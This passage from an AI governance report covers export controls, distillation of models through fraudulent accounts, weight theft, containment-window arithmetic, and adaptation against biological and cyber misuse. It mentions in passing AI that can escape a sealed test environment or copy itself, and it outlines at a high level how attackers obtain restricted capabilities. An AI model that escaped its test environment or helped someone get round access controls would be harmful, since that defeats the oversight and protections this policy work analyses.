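| Export ban | AI that is very good at writing and running malicious code, escaping a sealed test environment or copying itself; models trained on China's most sensitive data |
| Licence | Weights and other core technology of models with at least 2 trillion parameters (weights), at least 10²⁶ training operations, or a place in the world's top ten |
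| Automatic licence after registration | Open-source development, and computing centres that Chinese companies run abroad |
| No control | Technology that is already public, and certain services that people use through a website, app or programming interface |

No released Chinese model was thought to have reached 10²⁶ operations by 20 October, and only four had more than 2 trillion parameters, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The top-ten test is much broader because the draft names no ranking body and a high place on one measure could be enough. GLM-5.2 is well below both numerical thresholds but reached second place on a programming leaderboard. A similar model might therefore need a licence, though GLM-5.2 is already public.

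China's commerce ministry says it wants to prevent misuse while supporting open source, and that automatic licences would let open-source exports proceed after registration, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, asks whether the scheme will be extra paperwork or a new way to control Chinese developers. It could easily become the second, because the ministry would have a record of every release and know which developer to contact if it wanted to stop one. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, likewise thinks Beijing is showing that it could shut off the supply, but is not doing so now.

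The proposed ban on exporting AI with strong hacking abilities could matter more than the licences. If officials applied it to a general-purpose model as capable as Mythos 5, the ban would make it illegal for a Chinese company to publish the weights for the world to download, which an American law could not do. But it would not stop China from using the model, so American officials would still need their own defences.

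The registration requirement took effect immediately, but it may not cover every release. ChinaTalk explains that it applies to sales, licensing deals and foreign takeovers, and that the form also has a question about exports without a contract, which may mean publishing weights. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) adds that running a covered model on computers abroad would count as an export. The exemption for technology that is already public gives developers a reason to release large models before the rule is final. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that the consultation was due to end on 15 November.

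The US and Chinese governments have taken almost opposite approaches. The US order in June restricted the use of a hosted model, while US export rules leave published weights alone. China's draft would control the weights but let foreigners keep using many hosted services. China's approach fits the technology better, because a company can cut off a hosted user later but can't recall weights once they are published.

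### Learning from another model's answers

Keeping the weights private doesn't prevent distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers. If the stronger model answered question x with text y, the new model adjusts its weights θ to make that answer more likely, by reducing

L(θ) = −Σ log p_θ(y | x)

over all the collected pairs. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. It doesn't reproduce the original weights, and the new model may be weak on anything the questions did not cover. But the stronger model's developer has already paid to work out what good answers look like.

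In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counted more than 16 million exchanges and attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, and its terms forbid customers from training competing models on Claude's answers. The three companies did not immediately respond to reporters' requests for comment.

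Outsiders can't check the accusation properly because the evidence is in Anthropic's own records. The company also competes with the three developers and supports tighter chip controls, which it said the episode justified. Still, the number of accounts is specific enough to take seriously. The reported figures average about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach, so a company has to look for patterns across many accounts to catch this kind of copying.

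Nobody outside the companies knows how much the answers helped. If each exchange contained 1,000 tokens, the total would be 16 billion tokens, about 0.1% of the text used in the main training of DeepSeek's V3 model. Good examples of reasoning or programming can be worth far more than their share of the text, but they can't replace the rest of the training. Distillation therefore probably explains some of the Chinese companies' progress, but much less than all of it.

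Developers can check customers' identities, limit how much each customer uses a model and close suspicious accounts. Each measure makes distillation slower and more expensive, but a company that sells a model's answers to the public can't be sure that no customer is saving them to train another model.

### Stolen weights and trusted users

In February 2023, Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for access. About a week later someone posted them on a public forum, and Meta's requests to take down copies could not undo the leak. Companies guard their most valuable models far more closely, but a 2024 RAND study concluded that they could not yet protect weights against a determined effort by the most capable states.

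Under tiered access, the developer runs the model itself instead of handing over the file, and gives different users different abilities. Most people get Fable 5, and when its classifiers block a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. Approved organisations can use Mythos 5 to look for flaws in important software, ideally before attackers have an equally good tool.

Restricting access to trusted users is easier to administer than a ban on foreigners, because a company can investigate a few hundred organisations but not the nationality of several hundred million users. The International Center for Law & Economics argues that policymakers should focus more on such controls on cloud services, identity and monitoring, and less on chips. The drawback is that someone has to choose the trusted users, and a large bank will probably qualify while the volunteers who maintain a program it relies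 on may not. OpenAI complied with the White House's request over GPT-5.6 but said that such a government process should not become "the long-term default".

Tiered access also needs a rule for when a weakness in the safeguards justifies withdrawing a model. Anthropic says perfect safeguards are probably impossible, and it is drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would rate a bypass by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily an attacker could use it, and how easily people could discover it. On Anthropic's account, the bypass in the Amazon report would score low on the first measure, since weaker models could do the same things. With such a scale, officials might still have disagreed, but they would have had to say what they thought the model added.

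## How long can controls hold while costs keep falling?

Controls on AI weaken as the cost of reproducing a capability falls, even if they work as intended. A group that can't buy access to a model or steal its weights may still be able to train an equivalent one, and doing so costs less each year. Simple arithmetic gives a rough idea of how long it takes before such a group can afford to, and how much time a control can add.

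### How a capability spreads

Pilz and colleagues illustrate the access and performance effects with three kinds of developer: a large investor, a company with a moderate budget and an individual. At first, none of them can train a model with a certain capability. As training becomes more efficient, the access effect brings that capability within reach of the large investor first, then the company, and eventually the individual. By then, because of the performance effect, the large investor can train a much better model for the same money.

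Suppose the capability costs $100 million to reproduce today and the cost falls by a factor of three each year. A developer with $10 million can afford it after 2.1 years, and one with $1 million after 4.2 years. By then, a leader that still spends $100 million can train a model that would cost $10 billion today. In practice, the leaders have also raised their budgets, which widens their lead.

Dangerous abilities will therefore usually appear first at a few large developers, which a government can supervise. But the developers may not notice an ability straight away, so part of the containment window could pass before anyone knows it has started. Pilz and colleagues warn that some abilities may become apparent only after a model is widely available.

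The leaders' advantage also shrinks when a task has a performance ceiling. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget now buys hardly any improvement, and smaller developers can catch up. In some fields, even a large lead may not help much with defence. Pilz and colleagues point out that a very capable protein-prediction model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model.

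### The growing burden of enforcement

*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma 2026), a RAND study, models what the access effect does to a government's controls. In the model, each actor compares the value of a capability with the cost of acquiring it, so more actors find it worth having as the cost falls. The government will tolerate some of them having it but has to stop the others, so its enforcement burden grows. If the burden becomes larger than the government can sustain, the controls fail, even if policy hasn't changed.

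A control that raises the cost of a technology mainly affects actors who were close to giving up anyway. Suppose a control raises the price of a hacking capability from $1 million to $3 million. A gang that expects to make $2 million from it will lose interest, but an intelligence service that values it at $50 million won't. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) makes the related argument that technical barriers alone are unlikely to change the incentives behind distillation.

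Suleyman's forecast that 20 capable developers will become 200 million in a decade implies roughly fivefold growth each year. Most would be harmless, but the authorities would have to find those who weren't. The table starts with 20 developers and an invented cost of $1 million a year to watch each one. The last column assumes a monitoring method whose total cost grows only with the square root of the number of developers.

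| Years from now | Actors to watch | Total cost at $1 million each | Total cost with the square-root method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | $20 million | $20 million |
| 1 | 100 | $100 million | $45 million |
| 2 | 500 | $500 million | $100 million |
| 4 | 12,500 | $12.5 billion | $500 million |

An authority with $500 million a year could keep up for two years with the first method and four with the second. Sytsma recommends investing in enforcement whose costs grow slowly. A cloud company, for example, can run the same automatic check on every new customer, whereas each inspection of a data centre takes an inspector's time. But the check misses anyone who owns the necessary hardware.

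Sytsma concludes that a regime fails only if three conditions hold at once, and that policy can influence two of them. In the table's illustration, which is not Sytsma's model, controls also fail only if three things happen together: the capability keeps getting cheaper, the lower cost brings in more actors, and the cost of watching them outgrows the budget. Governments can do little about the falling cost of the capability, because chips and algorithms improve in many countries. They can influence how many actors it brings in by giving legitimate users a good legal alternative, and how much monitoring costs by choosing a better enforcement method.

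AI companies already find it hard to establish who their customers are. The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google supplied AI services to Singaporean subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. This was legal because American restrictions on such services don't extend from a parent company to its subsidiaries. Feldman (2026), in *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence*, reports that a network of resellers also illegally supplies Chinese customers with access to the best American models. Feldman thinks Washington has the tools to pursue the resellers, but each case would take investigators' time, and new resellers could replace them.

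### Calculating the containment window

Suppose a capability costs C dollars to reproduce, an excluded actor has B dollars, and the cost falls by a factor of r each year. After t years the cost is C/rᵗ. The actor can afford the capability when this equals B, so the containment window is

t = ln(C/B) / ln r.

A control that multiplies the cost by m lengthens the window by ln m / ln r. The following illustrative figures are for a capability that costs $100 million, an actor with $1 million and a control that triples the cost.

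| Yearly fall in cost | Window without the control | Time the control adds | Window with the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 12 months | 5.2 years |
| 6-fold | 2.6 years | 7 months | 3.2 years |
| 16-fold | 1.7 years | 5 months | 2.1 years |
| 60-fold | 1.1 years | 3 months | 1.4 years |

The first row is the most relevant to someone who has to train the model, because the 3-fold rate is close to the estimates for training an equivalent model. The faster rates are closer to those for the price of running one. Even for training, estimates of algorithmic progress are so uncertain that the window could be anywhere from 2.2 to 4.7 years.

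If the cost of a capability falls by a factor of r each year, a control has to multiply that cost by r to delay an actor by a year. To keep the actor out permanently, it would have to do this again every year. If costs fall 3-fold each year, the capability would have to be 243 times as expensive after five years as it would be without the control. Export controls that make chips two or three times as expensive fall far short of that, although a year's delay may still be very useful.

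The window also depends on who the government wants to exclude. At the 3-fold rate, it is 2.1 years for an actor with $10 million and under eight months for one with $50 million. Controls therefore stop excluding the richest actors first, then progressively poorer ones. *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) describes this gradual spread as more like climate change, in which many people acting separately add to a common risk, than like the nuclear bomb.

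Delays in noticing a danger matter more when costs fall quickly. If officials take six months to recognise a capability, they lose 12% of the window at the 3-fold rate but 30% at the 16-fold rate.

### The fastest route

If someone publishes or steals a model's weights, an excluded actor doesn't have to train a model and only has to pay to run it. *Artificial Influence* (2023) put the cost of running an open model the size of GPT-3 on rented chips at less than $20 an hour. With $1 million, the actor in the example could run such a model for at least 50,000 hours. A window that should have lasted years can therefore end within days of the weights being published or stolen.

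Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, treats the containment window as the shortest of several waiting times. An actor may develop the capability independently, steal or distil a model, wait for a leak, buy access through an intermediary, or download a competitor's open release. If T₁ to Tₙ are the waiting times for these routes, then

T = min(T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ).

Nobody knows in advance when a theft or a release will happen, so Commey assumes each route succeeds at a constant rate, λ. If the routes are independent, their rates add up, and the average wait until the first success is 1 divided by the total.

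Suppose an actor would need four years on average to train an equivalent model or ten to steal one, and another developer would release one openly after an average of one year. These invented figures give rates of 0.25, 0.1 and 1 per year, or 1.35 in total. The average wait is then about nine months, shorter than for any single route because any of the three may succeed early. Preventing all theft would add only about three weeks. If the open release took two years on average, the wait would rise to 14 months.

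In this example, a government would do best to focus on open releases. That may be the wrong priority for a completely new capability that no competitor is close to matching, since theft could be the quickest route to it. The routes are also not fully independent, because a single published breakthrough could make models easier to train and to distil.

Distillation followed by publication spreads capabilities particularly fast, because one company does the work and everyone else can copy the result for free. In July 2026, the US Treasury Secretary announced an investigation into Chinese theft of intellectual property, after speculation that Moonshot AI had used American companies' technology to train its open-weight model Kimi K3, according to the Atlantic Council. The speculation may be wrong, but if it is right, restricting who could download American weights would have made no difference,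 because Moonshot would have needed only the models' answers.

AI capabilities may spread more slowly through published models. China's most powerful models are unlikely to remain free to download, as Fedasiuk predicts in *The Looming Closure of China’s AI Frontier* (2026). Restricting downloads would help controls hold longer against individuals and small groups around the world, but it would do little to exclude the Chinese government, which could still use the models at home.

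Commey is most concerned about who has to wait for a substitute when a model is restricted. A state or a rich criminal group has several ways to get one, while the volunteers who maintain a piece of software may have none. In the baseline, Commey assumes that sophisticated attackers get a substitute after about 1.05 years on average and ordinary defenders after 1.43. On those assumptions, 61% of the attackers but only 50% of the defenders would have one within a year, so restricting the model would give attackers an advantage.

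Developers may still have reason to withhold some things. Opportunistic attackers have few other ways to get the capability, so a restriction may keep nearly all of them out. Commey finds that either controlled access or open release can be the better policy, depending on the assumptions.

### Testing the assumptions

If better algorithms cut the computing needed for a capability by a factor of 2.8 a year, a developer with a sixteenth of the leader's computing power would need 2.7 years to match the leader's current model. China's progress is a rough check on this arithmetic. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, the United States has about 16 times as much AI computing power as China, but China's best models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier.

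That calculation unrealistically assumes that the follower's resources stay fixed. If its computing power grows fivefold a year, as the training compute of frontier models has, it would need only about a year to catch up. The actual lag is shorter still, at about six months. National totals are a poor guide to how much computing power one developer can use for one model, but distillation, rented chips and published research probably explain part of the difference. The simple formula may therefore overestimate how long controls can hold back well-funded rivals.

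Growing budgets shorten the window for smaller actors too. If the actor with $1 million doubles its budget every year, the window at the 3-fold rate falls from 4.2 years to 2.6.

**Steady decline.** Costs may fall in jumps. At the threefold rate, a new training method that cut the cost tenfold would shorten the window by 2.1 years. Progress could also slow. If the cost fell sixfold in the first year and then halved each year, the window would last 5.1 years, compared with 2.6 if it kept falling sixfold a year. A government can't tell in advance which will happen, so it shouldn't rely on the whole calculated window.

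**Stable demand.** Demand for uncontrolled technology depends on the alternatives. RAND's *Buying Time Against AI Proliferation* (2026) models how users choose between channels that society can and can't monitor, and examines when a change in their relative costs reduces uncontrolled spread, has no effect or makes it worse. Suppose a company pays $1,000 a month for a hosted model and could run an open one itself for $1,200. If new identity checks add $300 a month in paperwork and delays, the company may switch to the open model, which nobody else can monitor. Cheap and convenient legal access could keep users in monitored channels.

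The value of a capability can also fall. A model that finds software flaws is worth less to a criminal once companies have repaired the flaws it can find. A capability might cost $100 million and be worth $1 million to an actor. If its cost falls threefold and its value halves each year, it will be worth buying after about 11 years. If its value stayed the same, the wait would be 4.2 years. Defences can therefore lengthen the wait as well as make use of it, but only for capabilities that they make less useful.

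Enforcement can also improve as costs fall. Earlier advances in technology did not lead to runaway nuclear proliferation, partly because states strengthened their controls in response. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) describes a race in which the technologies for hiding a weapons programme and for detecting one both improve. AI controls face a similar contest, except that a nuclear programme needs large facilities and a small AI project may not. Methamphetamine producers also adapted within 18 months of losing half of their precursor supply. If an AI company gets better at spotting groups of fraudulent accounts, resellers will probably spread their requests across more accounts.

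## What can still be controlled once a model is widely available?

Once a capable model is free to download, a government can no longer decide who has it, but it may still be able to control the other things people need to do harm with it. Someone with excellent instructions for making a virus, for example, still needs biological material and a laboratory. Sytsma recommends preparing these downstream controls during the containment window, because the other things an attack requires may stay scarce after the model is common.

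*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) calls the broader approach adaptation. Adaptation reduces the harm from capabilities that have already spread, whereas chip controls, licences and access limits are meant to change which capabilities exist or who has them. Climate policy makes a similar distinction between cutting emissions and preparing for a warmer world.

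### From an answer to an attack

The table follows a biological attack and a cyberattack in general terms, from planning to harm.

| Attack | Step | Who or what can stop it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | Plan the work | The AI company, if it hosts the model | Models on private computers |
| Biological | Obtain a pathogen or its DNA | Licensed laboratories, DNA suppliers | Natural sources, suppliers that don't screen |
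| Biological | Produce it | Equipment sellers, the difficulty of the work | Most equipment has many lawful users |
| Biological | Spread it | Doctors, vaccines, protective equipment | Infections that doctors notice late |
| Cyber | Find a flaw | Software makers, if they find and fix it first | Nobody can see a search on a private computer |
| Cyber | Break in | Email and network companies, the target's security staff | Old systems that nobody maintains |
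| Cyber | Steal data or shut systems down | Staff who disconnect machines, backups | Stolen secrets can't become secret again |
| Cyber | Collect a ransom | Banks and cryptocurrency exchanges | Attackers who only want to cause damage |

A biological attacker has to obtain specific physical materials, which a supplier may refuse to provide. New U.S. rules on DNA orders strengthen this safeguard, and biosecurity experts gave them "tempered praise," according to Homeland Security Newswire.

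A cyberattacker doesn't need any such ingredient. Someone can run an open-weight model at home, search a program's published code for flaws and practise on a private copy, so the target may be the first outsider with a chance to notice.

### 153 novices in a laboratory

If laboratory work is difficult enough, it protects against people who have only a model's instructions. AI already helps novices a lot with biology problems that can be done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult questions and design problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with access to AI models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet.

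Novices using AI scored 28% on a test of 322 virology troubleshooting questions, while leading experts scored 22%, according to the Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The latest models scored 55% to 61% without human help, so the novices were not using them as effectively as they could have.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether this advantage carries over to practical work. Between June and August 2025, they brought 153 people with very little laboratory experience into a laboratory near Boston for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They randomly assigned 77 to use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

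The tasks modelled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that causes no known disease. The core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Staff set goals but gave no instructions, and the assessors did not know which group had produced each sample.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference of one person isn't evidence that AI made people worse at the task.

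AI did seem to help with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. It was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

The researchers pooled the results from all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The true effect could be anything from a modest reduction to a large increase, but they put the probability that AI helped at about 85%.

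The trial was too small to settle whether AI helps. The team had expected 18.8% of people to complete the core sequence without AI and 40.4% with it. Because so few did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The researchers also supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did the tasks separately, so the result is weak evidence of whether a novice could set up a laboratory and complete a whole project.

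### Would a 2026 model help more?

Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks to see how much this mattered.

The practical work in the DNA task may have been less of an obstacle than the original study's results suggested. Participants had to choose the right pieces from a set of 17. The study recorded 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right ones, and only 12 of them (21%) succeeded. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong pieces, and some used them. Only 29 used the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt, so the success rate in the practical work may have been as high as 41%.

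Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants. A new trial could well find a larger benefit, though better advice may not improve results. The 29 may also have been the most able participants, in which case others would have done worse even with the right pieces.

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, warn against relying on people's lack of laboratory experience for security. They say beginners can learn basic techniques within weeks but need years to learn to diagnose an unfamiliar failure. The trial's results fit this distinction, since more than half of each group grew the cells without a teacher but very few people completed the whole sequence.

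AI also still struggles to decide what to do after an experiment. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave five leading AI agents 20 such decisions from real laboratory records, and the best two met only about 41% of the criteria. The test is small and comes from a start-up. One-sentence hints showed that the agents had much of the knowledge they needed, so this weakness may not last.

Nobody appears to have published a randomised laboratory trial with 2026 models. In a post for METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, one of the trial's authors calls for a new one about every six months. The first cost $1.9 million, which is little for a company that spends billions on computing, and the author says skilled staff are harder to find than money. The author adds that testing after release makes sense only if the developer can still tighten the safeguards. Developers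 can't do this once they have published a model's weights.

### Avoiding, defending against and remedying harm

Bernardi and colleagues sort adaptation into measures that avoid a harmful use, defend against it, or remedy the damage. Suppose a criminal uses a free model to write convincing emails to a weapons manufacturer's staff in order to steal its designs. The company can make the attempt harder by hiding staff contact details, and the threat of prosecution may deter the criminal. If the emails arrive anyway, staff training and strict limits on who can open the designs make theft less likely. If the criminal still gets in, false documents planted among the real ones make the stolen files less useful.

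The same approach works for an attack on a power grid. International agreements can make it easier to catch the attackers, AI can help engineers find and repair flaws, and hospitals can keep backup generators, which work regardless of which model the attackers used, if any.

But adaptation takes time. Bernardi and colleagues point out that societies took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood. They use "resilience" to mean the capacity to adapt by repeatedly identifying risks, choosing responses and checking whether the responses work.

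Jackson (2026) makes an economic case for resilience in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a RAND paper. He expects damaging AI incidents to become common, drawing on the sociologist Charles Perrow's argument that accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly connected systems. A country's gain from AI is then what remains after these losses, so a country that adopts AI later but manages the risks better could gain more than an earlier adopter.

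To illustrate with invented figures, suppose one country gains $100 billion a year from AI and loses $40 billion a year to accidents and misuse. A second country starts two years later, also gains $100 billion a year, and loses only $15 billion a year. The second country's total net benefit overtakes the first's about seven years after the first country starts.

Jackson's argument is most convincing for frequent accidents that a country can recover from. It is less useful for deciding how much to spend preparing for a catastrophe that may never happen.

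### Giving defenders a head start

The containment window is most useful if defenders get a new capability before attackers do. Bernardi and colleagues suggest using the most advanced models to find and fix software flaws before freely available models can exploit them. Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos 5 for this purpose, but the June 2026 order, which was meant to keep attackers out, interrupted that access for two weeks. There is little public evidence yet of how many attacks such access has prevented.

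After a flaw is found and fixed, people still have to install the fix. If half of the remaining vulnerable computers are updated each month, a two-month head start leaves 25% vulnerable, while a six-month head start leaves less than 2%. The WannaCry attack infected many vulnerable computers two months after Microsoft had released a fix. Hospitals and small utilities may therefore need help installing updates more than a better model for finding flaws.

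The British government set up an AI Biosecurity Lab in late 2026 to speed up work on vaccines and medicines and to keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the lab has £100 million of public money and commitments of up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, and that Google DeepMind plans to offer it trusted access to its models. The lab is too new for anyone to know whether this approach works.

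A head start ends early if outsiders can rebuild the restricted tool. Some developers of specialised biology models withhold technical details, partly to prevent misuse. Britain's AI Security Institute has built a test of whether AI coding agents can recreate such models from limited public information (*Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?*, 2026). As agents get better at this, withholding the details will delay outsiders less.

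### When attackers have the advantage

If attackers and defenders get the same model, some of its capabilities may help attackers more, however well defenders prepare. A hacker can choose one target and may need only one flaw, while defenders have to protect everything. A new virus could spread around the world within weeks, but developing and manufacturing a vaccine takes months.

Software defenders have some advantages. They can check a program before releasing it, and a single fix protects every computer that installs it. As they repair the easier flaws, those that remain are harder to find. These methods work badly for old systems that nobody maintains, so owners may have to disconnect or replace them.

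Downstream control is weak against cyberattacks because they require no scarce ingredient. However, many of the worst attacks would do damage through physical equipment, such as pumps and power stations. Operators can keep manual controls and spare parts that an intruder can't disable over a network. These limit the damage from a shutdown, but they don't prevent the theft of medical records.

Attackers may keep a larger advantage in biology, which is a good reason to keep dangerous materials scarce. Governments can also prepare defences that don't depend on knowing the pathogen in advance, such as cleaner indoor air and stocks of protective masks. Adaptation may still not be enough for the most dangerous capabilities, and Bernardi and colleagues present it as an addition to controls on models, not a replacement.

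### The costs for liberty and research

Monitoring DNA suppliers, equipment sellers, cloud companies and banks would affect far more people than supervising a few AI developers. Suppose these businesses check 10 million transactions a year, of which 10 are malicious, and wrongly flag 1% of the harmless ones. They would flag about 100,000 harmless transactions to catch at most 10 malicious ones. The false alarms would delay research, and the records could let a government see who is studying what.

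Controls on models have similar drawbacks. Bernardi and colleagues note that blocking a model's answers on virology also hinders students and scientists who work on disease. As training gets cheaper, supervising every capable developer could eventually mean supervising private citizens. Monitoring a few suppliers of a dangerous ingredient may be less intrusive.

Governments can reduce the burden by choosing inputs that are hard to replace and have few lawful buyers, and by giving customers quick decisions and a right of appeal. But they can be only so selective. RAND warns that no single safeguard is enough and recommends several layers, Hindustan Times reports, and each extra check is likely to catch more honest customers. Many other defences, such as vaccines, backup generators and software fixes, protect people without anyone having to monitor what they buy or read.
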